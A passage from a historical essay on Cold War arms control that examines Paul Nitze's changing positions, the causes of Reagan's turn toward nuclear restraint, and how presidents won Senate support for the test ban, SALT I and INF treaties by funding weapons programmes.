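But spite can't explain what he objected to, because the *Foreign Affairs* article came out six months before the Plains meeting. He had also been telling Nixon's officials to focus on throw-weight since at least October 1972, when he worked in the administration himself. Being excluded does help explain how loudly he objected, and perhaps which side he took in public. In 1972, while in government, he had testified for an agreement he disliked, and he might well have done the same for SALT II if Carter had hired him.

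### The walk in the woods

President Reagan took office in 1981 and put Nitze in charge of talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). The Soviets were deploying SS-20s, missiles that could reach every capital in Western Europe. NATO planned to respond by deploying American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles by the end of 1983. Reagan offered to cancel both deployments if the Soviets scrapped all their intermediate-range missiles. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had promoted this "zero option" believing Moscow would reject it. Nitze thought it was a good opening position but didn't expect the Soviets to accept it.

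In July 1982, on a walk near Geneva, Nitze showed his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, a set of papers that Washington had not cleared. They included fifteen elements of a possible compromise. The Soviets would reduce their SS-20s, and NATO would deploy only cruise missiles. The United States would give up the Pershing II and convert a limited number of its older, shorter-range Pershings instead.

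Neither government adopted the package. In Washington, supporters of the zero option were furious. James Wilson recounts that Richard Boverie, the White House official responsible for arms control, warned that Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation" and might have undercut the president's offer. But Nitze kept his job, and by the following spring Reagan himself was offering an interim deal that would allow each side the same number of warheads rather than none.

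Nitze had just helped to block one treaty, and now he was exceeding his instructions to get another. Part of the explanation seems to be that he had become a negotiator, and a negotiator's success depends on reaching a deal. In January 1988 he wrote that an agreement on strategic weapons would be "a fitting cap to my career and to the memoir". But he wouldn't take just any deal. When the Soviets walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, he advised Reagan to make no substantive concessions to bring them back. At a White House meeting the next year, he said that interim agreements were "all poison".

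His theory also gave him a reason to bargain in 1982. He feared that protests in Western Europe would stop NATO from deploying its missiles at all, leaving it with nothing to counter the Soviet SS-20s. If so, it made sense to trade the Pershings away while Moscow still worried about them. The forecast was wrong. West Germany's parliament approved the deployment in November 1983, and in 1987 the superpowers signed a treaty eliminating that class of missiles, which was more or less the zero option.

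### Inside and outside on START

In Reagan's second term, Nitze advised both the president and Secretary of State George Shultz. He drafted a four-sentence "strategic concept" for dealing with Moscow that called for radical cuts in offensive weapons, then a gradual shift towards defences, and eventually the elimination of nuclear weapons. Reagan had his own reasons for wanting abolition. James Wilson believes Nitze did not think it achievable at the time. If so, Nitze publicly supported abolition more than a decade before he believed in it.

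He was more careful about missile defence. In February 1985 he said that any system must work, survive attack and cost less to expand than the extra Soviet missiles needed to overwhelm it. McNamara had rejected missile defence in the 1960s because it failed that last test. Nitze kept the test but did not prejudge whether a new system could pass it. Enthusiasts for Reagan's defence programme accused him of trying to kill it.

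He also led the American experts who worked out the basic formula for START, a treaty on strategic weapons. By early 1988 the Soviets had agreed to halve their throw-weight, while the United States would not have to cut its own. Nitze had wanted this for a decade and a half. He pushed hard to finish the treaty before Reagan left office, until the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked him, "what kind of pot are you smoking, Paul?"

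When President Bush took office, he offered Nitze only an emeritus role, which Nitze declined. In October 1990 Nitze proposed in print that the United States drop START and go straight to a more ambitious treaty. The terms still rested on the formula he had helped negotiate.

The journalist Strobe Talbott argued in a 1988 book that Nitze opposed deals when he was out of government and embraced them when he was in. Nitze rejected the charge, but his treatment of START is very good evidence for it. The best defence of Nitze is that Moscow was much weaker by 1990 and might have conceded more. The follow-on treaty that Bush signed in January 1993 was meant to eliminate every land-based missile with multiple warheads. But this defence is hard to reconcile with Nitze's own view in 1989 that Soviet military capabilities had not changed substantially.

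### Why give up the bomb?

The events of 1989 should have troubled Nitze more than they did. By his own reckoning the Soviets still had nuclear superiority, so his theory implied they would take risks to hold on to Eastern Europe. In October he said publicly that they might use force against Poland or Hungary. Two weeks later the Berlin Wall opened and Moscow did not intervene. James Wilson writes that Gorbachev's conduct "negated his entire theory of nuclear weapons and risk-taking". That may be slightly too strong, since a leader can have leverage and decline to use it. But Nitze had always insisted on judging the Soviets by their capabilities rather than their intentions, and here their intentions decided the outcome. He didn't revise the theory, and in December 1989 he was still urging the Pentagon to ask for deeper cuts in heavy Soviet missiles.

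What did move him was a demonstration of weapons. He had argued against an all-out war with Iraq in January 1991, but he was struck by how well precision-guided bombs took apart the Iraqi command network. He also noticed that the enormous American nuclear arsenal had not made Saddam Hussein back down. His views then changed in stages:

- In May 1992 he favoured deep cuts, but wanted American strategic forces at least equal to those of the former Soviet Union, plus a reserve as large as all other arsenals combined.
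- In January 1994 he wrote that conventional weapons might make nuclear ones "largely obsolete for the most practical and fundamental strategic missions". The United States should still keep an overwhelming nuclear force, though it might never need to use it.
- In October 1999 he saw "no compelling reason" not to get rid of the arsenal unilaterally.

In *A Threat Mostly To Ourselves* (1999), Nitze argued that he could think of no circumstances in which using nuclear weapons would be wise, even in retaliation, because hitting any target would kill many innocent people. He wrote that conventional weapons could now land within three feet of their targets and destroy almost anything. He thought the United States should use them pre-emptively, when necessary, against "rogue states" that clearly intended to exploit a nuclear capability.

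Much of this follows from the old theory that weapons matter because of what they let a president do in a crisis. A president who would never fire a nuclear weapon gets little leverage from owning one, whereas a threat to hit a particular building with a conventional bomb is easy to believe. Nitze proposed giving up weapons he thought useless and relying on a kind in which his country led the world. This is barely restraint by the usual definition, since he didn't expect to lose any advantage.

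The argument fails when applied to Russia. In 1994 Nitze had acknowledged that American conventional weapons could not fully counter a first-class nuclear arsenal like Russia's. The 1999 article doesn't explain why they now could. On his own theory, a United States with no nuclear weapons facing a Russia with thousands would be the Nitze scenario at its worst. The theory and the Gulf War can explain his 1994 position, but not his move to unilateral abolition. To make that move, he must either have stopped worrying that Russia would use its arsenal for blackmail or have decided that killing hundreds of thousands of innocent people was wrong whatever the balance.

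The moral objection may not have been new. *The Strange Career of Paul Nitze*, a hostile profile on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, attributes to him a 1958 report for the National Council of Churches that rejected nuclear retaliation on Christian grounds. This is weak evidence, because the profile was meant to portray him as a secret disarmer and a church committee's report may not reflect his private views.

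Nitze developed this position over seven years, starting with a piece he published at 85, so the article is hard to attribute simply to old age. Age probably mattered more by freeing him. By the 1992 election he had stopped hoping for high office, and a former official with no prospects can propose things that would disqualify a candidate for a job. Like McNamara, he also made his past sound closer to his later views than it was. He wrote in 1999 that the walk in the woods had "at least addressed" the possibility of eliminating nuclear weapons between the two sides, but the package he showed Kvitsinsky would have left both sides with nuclear missiles in Europe.

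### How long a calculated turn lasts

In Nye's terms, most of this was simple learning. Nitze's goal was still an America free to act without fear of blackmail, but he changed his mind about which weapons served it. Someone who learns this way can change his position a great deal without embarrassment, because he never has to admit he was wrong about anything fundamental, and he can change it back just as easily. In 1969 Nitze favoured a ban on MIRVs. By March 1970 he opposed it, because American forces had come to depend on them and a Soviet negotiator had explained how easily either side could fool inspectors.

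Nitze's 1999 position was open to the same kind of revision. He assumed that precise conventional weapons could reach whatever a president needed to hit, and that no great power would use a nuclear monopoly against the United States. If rivals had buried their weapons, kept them moving or built much larger arsenals, his theory would have led him to favor rearming.

The people who knew Nitze's theory best did not adopt his conclusion either. Paul Wolfowitz had been his intern in 1969 and served with him on Team B, and in 1993 he became dean of the Washington school named after Nitze. Wolfowitz and Donald Rumsfeld had seen the same Gulf War as Nitze and shared his worry that a hostile state with a few nuclear weapons could frighten an American president into backing down. But Rumsfeld later chaired a commission that warned of a growing missile threat, and the administration in which both men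 went on to serve withdrew from the ABM Treaty that Nitze had helped to negotiate.

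## Ronald Reagan: a change while in power

McNamara and Nitze took their strongest positions for restraint after leaving government, but Ronald Reagan took his as president. When he took office in January 1981, he had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors had negotiated and had called SALT II an act of appeasement. In December 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. Retirement can't explain this change, so Reagan is the main test of whether hawks turn toward restraint while in power.

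Reagan came to restraint by a different route from Nitze's. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, said Reagan knew nothing about warheads or throw-weight and had no interest in them. The historian Melvyn Leffler quotes him in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), along with other advisers who found the president impossible to read. Colin Powell, Reagan's last national security adviser, saw him a dozen times a day and still couldn't tell whether he agreed with what he was hearing. Reagan also kept a diary, which historians can compare with his aides' later accounts.

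### From Cheyenne Mountain to the Senate vote

In July 1979 Reagan toured NORAD, the command centre inside a Colorado mountain where officers watch for incoming missiles. Martin Anderson, an adviser who went with him, recalled that Reagan asked what they could do about a single Soviet missile heading for an American city. They said they could track it but not stop it. Anderson published the story in 1988, five years after Reagan launched his missile defence programme, so it may have been embellished.

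In March 1982 the government rehearsed a nuclear war in an exercise called Ivy League. Thomas Reed, one of Reagan's national security aides, wrote two decades later that the president watched red dots, each marking a Soviet warhead, spread across a map of the United States until they covered it. Reagan also learned how the SIOP, the American plan for nuclear war, worked. The fragility of the American warning system stunned him, according to the CIA's review of *The Brink*, a book by the journalist Marc Ambinder. He made clear that in a surprise attack he would stay in the White House and die there.

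A year later his language was as harsh as ever. On 8 March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an evil empire, and on 23 March he announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Yet in the "evil empire" speech he also called for cuts in nuclear arsenals and, one day, "their total elimination", as Simon Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020).

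On 10 October 1983, at Camp David, Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that a nuclear war never happened.

In the second week of November, Reagan travelled through Japan and South Korea while NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise that practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. On 11 November, the exercise's last day, he told the Japanese parliament that he dreamed of banishing nuclear weapons from the earth. On 16 November he talked with George Shultz, the secretary of state, about a "pipe line outside the bureaucracy" to the Soviets, according to diary extracts published by the National Security Archive (2013).

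Historians quote the entry for 18 November most. Reagan felt that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them, without going soft on them, that nobody intended to attack. The same day, defence secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed him on the complete American plan for a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". He was also preparing for the broadcast of the film *The Day After*, which he regarded as propaganda. Shultz would go on air afterwards and argue that it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". About 100 million Americans watched the film on 20 November.

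On 9 December officials briefed Reagan on Soviet plans for a long nuclear war. He wished that "some of our pacifist loud talkers" could see the information.

Then, on 16 January 1984, he gave a televised speech in a much friendlier tone. He stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war, repeated his hope of ridding the world of nuclear weapons, and imagined a Russian couple and an American couple sheltering from the rain and finding that they had plenty to talk about. In March he asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or whether the "huffing and puffing" was propaganda, according to the National Security Archive (2014). In June he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us", and that he wanted to meet Konstantin Chernenko, the new Soviet leader, to find out.

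Chernenko died in March 1985 before meeting Reagan, and Mikhail Gorbachev succeeded him. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November and jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In October 1986, in Reykjavik, they came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years, Reagan refused, and they left without signing anything. In December 1987 they signed the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 to 5.

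### How dangerous was Able Archer?

Several writers believe that Able Archer, an annual NATO exercise, nearly caused a nuclear war in 1983 and that the near miss changed Reagan's mind. In that year's script, Soviet troops invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then crossed into West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually launched an all-out nuclear attack. The exercise was a rehearsal for headquarters staff, so no troops moved to act it out. But NATO had changed its procedures and message formats that year, and on paper its forces moved through every stage from normal readiness to general alert.

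Parts of the Soviet military reacted as they normally would only in a crisis. Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and hold it at thirty minutes' readiness. If the order covered the whole force, it applied to at least 108 aircraft. American eavesdroppers later reported that another Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". General Leonard Perroots, the senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, knew only part of this when he advised his commander not to raise the American alert level. He wrote in 1989 that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known the rest.

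The Office of the Historian printed his memorandum in a 2021 volume of diplomatic records, but the State Department has since republished the volume without it. The National Security Archive (2025), which posted copies of the missing pages, says this is the first known case of the department removing documents it had already published in that series.

Perroots's complaint led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, to investigate. The board interviewed more than 75 officials and concluded in 1990 that the United States might, without meaning to, have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It also criticised the intelligence agencies for telling Reagan so confidently in 1984 that Soviet leaders feared no imminent attack.

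Miles thinks the agencies were right. The board had relied on Western sources, while he used archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries. In their reports, Czechoslovak and East German intelligence described Able Archer as a routine exercise and showed that they knew its script. The Soviet Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Soviet forces ended their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase, which would have been unlikely if they expected an attack. Miles also traces most of the alarming accounts to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain.

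This is strong evidence against the claim that Soviet leaders were about to strike first, but weaker evidence that nothing could have gone wrong. Much of the Soviet record remains closed, and a local commander with armed aircraft could have misread an American alert whatever the Politburo thought. The argument about Reagan doesn't depend on settling this, because what matters for his turn is what he believed about Soviet fear and when he came to believe it. Miles accepts that some people in the West sincerely, though in his view wrongly, thought the exercise had nearly caused a war.

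### Did fear change his mind?

Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), disputes the conventional view that Washington simply responded to changes Gorbachev made. Her best evidence is that the January 1984 speech came fourteen months before Gorbachev took power. She argues that the alarms of the previous autumn caused the speech: the airliner, the film, the war plan briefing and Able Archer. This is the personal exposure explanation, and the diary seems at first to fit it very well. Within weeks of the frightening film and briefing, Reagan was looking for ways to talk to Moscow.

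Reagan drew hawkish conclusions from these frights. The film persuaded him that America needed a deterrent, and the December briefing left him annoyed with pacifists. On 18 November, the day of the war plan briefing, he was arranging to use the film to defend his existing policy. The Ivy League exercise had shown him the simulated destruction of his country twenty months earlier, and he still went on to give the "evil empire" speech. These experiences may have strengthened his dislike of nuclear war, but on their own they didn't make him friendlier to the Soviet Union.

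The evidence that Able Archer caused the change is even weaker. American intelligence agencies paid little attention to the Soviet reaction that November, and at the end of December the CIA judged that Soviet leaders did not expect a military confrontation soon. The Heritage Foundation's review of *1983* and *The Brink* states that officials briefed Reagan on Soviet fears of an American first strike on 18 November. His diary for that day instead describes a briefing about the American plan and doesn't mention the exercise.

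Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave differing accounts of how much the war scare affected the president. In 1988 he said that neither Gordievsky's reports nor the war scare had shaped Reagan's policy. He described the January speech as a natural step in a "long-planned shift", because Reagan had always meant to build up strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. In a 2009 interview, however, McFarlane recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was on Reagan's mind during the Asian trip, and that they had discussed it several times.

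Neither version is very satisfactory. In the 2009 version, Reagan worries about a reaction that American intelligence had barely begun to study. In the 1988 version, the date is awkward, because January 1984 was a full year before the second term began. The National Security Archive also points out that McFarlane remembered that Reagan wanted to ignore Soviet paranoia, whereas the diary shows that he wanted to do something about it. That is a fair objection to McFarlane's memory, but it doesn't show that Able Archer gave Reagan the idea.

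The same group's 2013 account gets the order of events wrong. It presents the "maybe they are scared of us" entry as Reagan's conclusion after weighing a "stunning array of indicators" of Soviet behaviour. Reagan wrote the entry on 14 June 1984, and that phrase comes from a memorandum that the CIA's director sent him five days later. In the diary, he cited a letter from Chernenko, which he thought lent support to "my idea". According to the National Security Archive, the advisory board's 1990 report says that Reagan "expressed surprise" and called the events "really scary" when he learned how dangerous they had been. He would have had less reason for surprise if he had already changed his policy because of them.

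The change in late 1983 was narrower than a reversal. Reagan began to suspect that Soviet leaders sincerely feared an American attack, although his own intelligence agencies told him in December and again the following May and August that the fear was mostly for show. He proposed to test his suspicion by meeting the Soviet leaders.

### The abolitionist who was there all along

Paul Lettow argues in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan had hated nuclear weapons since the 1940s and wanted to get rid of them, so he did not reverse his position in office. In Lettow's account, Reagan expected the build-up to bring the Soviets to the negotiating table and SDI to make abolition safe, since a country with a working shield could safely give up its missiles.

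The dates support Lettow's account over Fischer's on this point. Reagan called for the elimination of nuclear weapons in March 1983, months before the film, and again in Tokyo before anyone in Washington had analysed the Soviet response to Able Archer. Leffler also finds that Reagan "fiercely wanted to talk to Soviet leaders from his first days in office". Reed recounts that when a political consultant asked Reagan in July 1980 why he was running for president, he replied, "To end the Cold War," adding that he wasn't sure how but "there has to be a way".

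In a rival anecdote from 1977, Reagan told Richard Allen, later his first national security adviser, that his approach to the Cold War was "We win, they lose." Leffler presents both anecdotes and leans towards the first. At a breakfast meeting in November 1983, senior officials agreed that they should not try to bring down the Soviet Union, though an earlier presidential directive can be read as calling for something close to that.

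A more serious objection to Lettow is that a president risks little by saying he wants abolition someday. He can say it while buying any number of missiles, and many of Reagan's listeners assumed he was doing just that. Reykjavik is better evidence because Reagan risked more there, discussing abolition with the Soviet leader against the instincts of his own side. Adelman thought the two men "were in fairyland". They spoke in a closed room, so the discussion is hard to explain as public relations.

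But he refused Gorbachev's demand to confine SDI testing to the laboratory, even for a chance of abolishing nuclear weapons. He offered to share the technology with Moscow, which Adelman thought was "crazy", so he didn't see this as a choice between peace and strength. Still, his refusal shows a limit to the restraint he had accepted. Benjamin Wilson's critique of arms control suggests testing converts by what they will give up. Reagan gave up missiles that his government had begun deploying only in 1983, but kept the programme he cared about most.

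Lettow's account also explains Reagan's aims better than his timing. If Reagan had wanted abolition since the 1940s and talks since 1981, those wishes alone don't explain why he changed his tone in January 1984 or why he had no treaty until 1987.

### The freeze movement and the 1984 election

Politics is an obvious possible explanation for the timing. From 1980 a mass movement campaigned for a nuclear freeze, an agreement by both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied for disarmament in New York in June 1982. That autumn voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that considered them, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives endorsed a freeze by 278 votes to 149. All the major candidates for the 1984 Democratic presidential nomination supported it.

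McFarlane said that White House officials saw the freeze movement as a threat to congressional support for new weapons and as "a serious partisan political threat that could affect the election in '84". Reagan campaigned hard against the freeze, saying in July 1982 that it would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail", and he never gave way on it. But his opponents were calling him a warmonger, and a president in that position could be expected to give a conciliatory speech ten months before an election. Electoral pressure would also explain why a shift that McFarlane said was planned for the second term came in the first.

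Christopher Ford, in *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), doubts that protest ever did much for arms control. He argues that American presidents got better agreements by resisting the movement and building weapons that Moscow would make concessions to remove. The INF Treaty supports his case. NATO deployed its missiles in late 1983 despite enormous demonstrations, and four years later the Soviets agreed to scrap theirs. If Washington had accepted a freeze in 1982, it would have had no Pershing II or cruise missiles in Europe to trade. But Ford's argument is about what made the bargain possible. The movement could still have made Reagan keener to be seen bargaining, as McFarlane's testimony suggests.

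Votes probably weren't the main cause, though, because Reagan went much further once he no longer needed them. He won 49 states in November 1984 and could not run again, then met Gorbachev at Geneva and Reykjavik and signed a treaty with him. After 1985, Leffler writes, many of Reagan's advisers and political allies disdained his abolitionism and distrusted Gorbachev. Reagan held to his view without needing votes and despite his allies' disapproval, so it probably wasn't just a response to incentives.

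Coalition incentives continued in the second term. The Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to rebels in Nicaragua, damaged Reagan badly from late 1986, and he would have welcomed a popular treaty. But the Reykjavik summit took place a month before the scandal broke. Politics explains at most the date and warmth of the January 1984 speech, and perhaps some of the hurry in 1987.

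### What Gorbachev changed

Barbara Farnham's explanation follows on from Fischer's. In a 2001 article she asked how Reagan, with his fierce convictions about communism, came to see the conflict "in terms of mutual misperception" by the end of his presidency. Her answer, as summarised in Wilson Quarterly's *The Limber Side of Reagan*, was that his beliefs were more flexible than they looked. He thought history had doomed communism, so he expected the Soviet Union to change, and he thought strong individuals could alter the world, so he expected to help change it. He also trusted personal experience above almost everything else. He was therefore ready to believe it when a Soviet leader came along who behaved differently.

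Reagan's change of belief was unusual because the new evidence confirmed something he already thought. An official who believed that the Soviet system could never reform would have had to abandon that belief to trust Gorbachev, and some of Reagan's advisers never did. Reagan only had to conclude that the change he had predicted was under way. He learned this mostly by meeting Gorbachev in person, so his case also involved personal exposure, though to an opponent rather than a danger.

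Farnham's account can't explain anything before March 1985, including the January speech and the wish to meet Chernenko, but it explains what came after better than the other accounts do. In 1984 Reagan wondered whether Soviet leaders were frightened. By the time he visited Moscow in May 1988, he had concluded that the Soviet Union itself was changing, a much larger conclusion than anything in his 1983 diary. When reporters asked about the "evil empire", he said he had been talking about another time.

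The four accounts conflict less than their proponents suggest, since they explain different parts of the record. Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons and believed in missile defence; he announced a missile defence programme in 1983 and was still protecting it in 1988. In late 1983 he began to change his view of Soviet fear, and his tactics with it, and the coming election gave him a reason to say so early. His view of Soviet intentions changed later, mainly because of Gorbachev. Judged issue by issue, like McNamara, Reagan changed his position on signing agreements with Moscow, but not on the freeze, which he always opposed, or on abolition, which he had favoured before he took office if Lettow is right.

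### Would he have got a treaty without Gorbachev?

Reagan's change probably did not produce the INF Treaty. He had been offering the zero option since 1981, and Brezhnev and Andropov had both refused it, as Weinberger expected. Accepting it meant that the Soviets would destroy about 1,850 missiles in exchange for about 850 American ones and let American inspectors into their bases. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev still tied any deal on these missiles to limits on SDI. He dropped that condition in February 1987, although Reagan had made no comparable concession in the meantime, and the treaty was signed within ten months.

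Admirers of SDI reply that Reagan produced Gorbachev's concessions by threatening a race the Soviets couldn't win. Some Soviet officials later said so. Gorbachev denied it in 1999, saying his experts thought SDI would never work and knew how to neutralise it if it did. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev thought American pressure had perhaps played "no role whatsoever". Both men had reason to deny that Washington had pushed them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Reagan’s Victory?*, the historian Vladislav Zubok takes the middle position that Gorbachev worried about SDI in the long term and saw it as a reason to pursue arms control. That would give Reagan's programme some credit, but other Soviet leaders had faced the same American build-up and walked out of the talks.

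A smaller agreement was possible without Gorbachev. Moscow had agreed to new talks two months before Chernenko died, and an older Soviet leadership might eventually have accepted Reagan's interim offer of 1983, which would have let each side keep the same number of intermediate-range warheads worldwide. That would have been traditional arms control, with both sides keeping missiles.

Progress also required an American president willing to accept Gorbachev's answer. Reagan's reputation as a hawk protected him at home, and Leffler calls him Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable partner". Many people around Reagan overestimated the strength of the Soviet regime and suspected a trick, and a president who shared their views might have let the opportunity pass. The two leaders wanted deeper cuts in long-range missiles than those they had inherited from their predecessors, but they never resolved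 their dispute over SDI, and START was unfinished when Reagan left office in January 1989.

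## Treaty support bought with weapons programmes

The Senate approved Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, and senators could vote for it without sharing his hatred of nuclear weapons. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so a president usually has to win over some hawks, who can demand something in return. They have generally asked for weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. A hawk who gets them can support a limit on one kind of weapon without changing his beliefs.

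Generals and senators made such bargains over the 1963 test ban treaty, the 1972 SALT I agreement and New START, a 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

### The Joint Chiefs and the test ban

In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground testing legal, which mattered a great deal to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Chiefs' *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), they had concluded in June that a ban on all tests would endanger national security unless it allowed explosions too small to detect and provided for on-site inspections.

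The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged the narrower treaty separately. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August, set four conditions. The treaty must not lock in a Soviet lead in any important weapons technology. Soviet cheating must not seriously upset the military balance. The United States must be able to withdraw easily. If the treaty fell short on either of the first two conditions, it must bring compensating advantages elsewhere.

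The treaty did fall short on the first. The Chiefs thought the Soviets were ahead in very large weapons and that the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere. The Soviets could probably erase the American lead in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. The Chiefs thought the political benefits compensated for this, since the treaty might deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

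They then asked for four safeguards:

- an "aggressive" and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly
- better means of detecting Soviet violations.

Their most serious worry was that "a euphoria in the West" would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defence. Nitze later made the same complaint about SALT. The safeguards were insurance against that reluctance, because they committed the government to spending on nuclear weapons just when the public might think the danger had passed.

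President Kennedy agreed to all of the Chiefs' safeguards. The Senate's party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, asked him for a letter to calm their colleagues, and Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four covered the safeguards, and the rest dealt with the president's freedom to use nuclear weapons in war, Soviet troops in Cuba, the status of East Germany, and nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Dirksen, the Republican leader, had already said he would vote for the treaty, but he expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" with other senators, according to The Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper. Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, still opposed the treaty. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

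The Chiefs supported the treaty partly because of the safeguards, but they also valued its effect on the Sino-Soviet split. Their statement contains no sign that they had come to see testing as dangerous or the Soviet Union as less hostile. In it they warned that "militant Communism remains committed to the destruction of our society". The main change since June was in the proposal, which now allowed the tests they most wanted.

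### What Nixon paid for SALT I

To win support for his arms control agreements, Nixon agreed to fund weapons he already wanted. Late in the negotiations his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs demanded newer strategic forces. Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber and to increase other parts of the defence budget. Henry Kissinger later wrote that the administration had been "determined to do" these things anyway. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) point out in *The Ratification Premium* that Nixon had asked Congress for more Trident money before he concluded the agreements.

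Nixon also needed the Senate's hawks to keep quiet because he wanted an overwhelming vote. Just before the Moscow summit, he told Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, to "pick off individual Senators" on the right and assure them that "the President is not being taken in". Haig expected trouble from right-wing Republicans but thought they had "nowhere else to go".

Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, spoke for hawks in both parties, and his endorsement had helped pass the test ban in 1963. He objected that the Interim Agreement left the Soviets with more missile launchers than the United States. The White House won him over by backing his amendment, which called for equality in any later agreement. After the votes, it also purged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to please hawks like him, though Nixon's officials were inclined to do so anyway.

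The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement to both houses as an executive agreement, and Congress approved it by 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House.

Jackson had backed two earlier agreements on terms he could accept, but he did not become a supporter of arms control in general, and he did not support the next treaty, SALT II. During the talks, President Carter's officials tried to keep him happy by letting his protégé, General Edward Rowny, represent the Joint Chiefs on the delegation. Rowny resigned just before the signing summit in 1979. Jackson compared the treaty to appeasement at Munich, although it gave the two sides equal numbers of launchers.

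### Why a hawk's word is worth buying

Most senators can't judge an arms treaty for themselves. "It hurts your head," Senator Lawton Chiles said of SALT, explaining that busy colleagues looked for someone they could trust. A hawk who supports a treaty is a good person to trust because hawks would normally be the first to object.

Americans make the same point when they say that only Nixon could go to China. He had made his name as an anti-communist, so few people could accuse him of being soft on communism when he visited Beijing in 1972. *When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1995) turns the saying into a model in which leaders know more than voters about whether a policy is needed, and voters know which way each leader leans.

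Suppose a government might face any of 100 situations with a rival. Concessions would be best for the country in 20 of them, keeping the current policy in 60, and a tougher policy in the other 20. The leader knows which situation the country is in, but voters know only these proportions.

A dove likes concessions, so he proposes them in the 20 situations that call for them and also in the 60 that don't call for any change. His proposal therefore has a 20 in 80, or 25 per cent, chance of being right, and voters reject it. A hawk dislikes concessions and proposes them only in the 20 situations where the need is overwhelming, so voters can be certain he is right and they vote yes.

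More generally, if concessions are the best policy with probability *p*, and toughness is best with the same probability, voters give a dove who proposes concessions a *p*/(1 − *p*) chance of being right. When *p* is below a third, that chance is less than one half, so voters reject his proposal even in the 20 cases where he is right.

The result depends on the hawk having no other reason to propose concessions, and a weapons programme offered in exchange for treaty support gives him one. Suppose the offer of a new bomber would lead him to also back needless concessions in 20 of the 60 middle cases. His endorsement would then be right in only 20 of 40 cases, making it no more reliable for voters than a coin toss.

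There is experimental evidence that voters treat hawks and doves differently. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found in a series of survey experiments that hawks are better placed than doves to start a reconciliation with an enemy. In one of these experiments, run in spring 2017, a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about a fictional president in 2027, during a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic (Mattes and Weeks, 2018). The researchers described him at random as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. He then either kept his existing policy or withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises.

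Making the gesture increased disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12, a hawk's advantage of 23 points. Participants then learned how China had responded. If it took advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, the dove more heavily. If it responded with friendship, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still less popular than if he had done nothing.

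So the hawk in this experiment also lost support, though less of it, and gained only if the gesture worked. That gives a hawkish president a reason to be selective about peace offers, but hardly an incentive to seek them. The experiment tested a withdrawal by a president, and voters may care less about treaties. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found that 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

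Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that a leader who doesn't answer to voters has little need of a hawk's credibility and can act on his wish for better relations. Foreign leaders prefer to deal with a dove in this position because he is keener to negotiate. Goldfien notes that Gorbachev made peace with Reagan as a dove, and finds the same pairing of an elected hawk and an unelected dove in the peace between Israel's Menachem Begin and Egypt's Anwar Sadat. Begin, whom Ziv counted among the Israeli leaders who stayed hawks, gave up the whole Sinai peninsula in that deal.

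### The price for a dove

Kreps and her co-authors moved the argument from voters to the Senate. In their model, a politician's satisfaction with a level of military spending is

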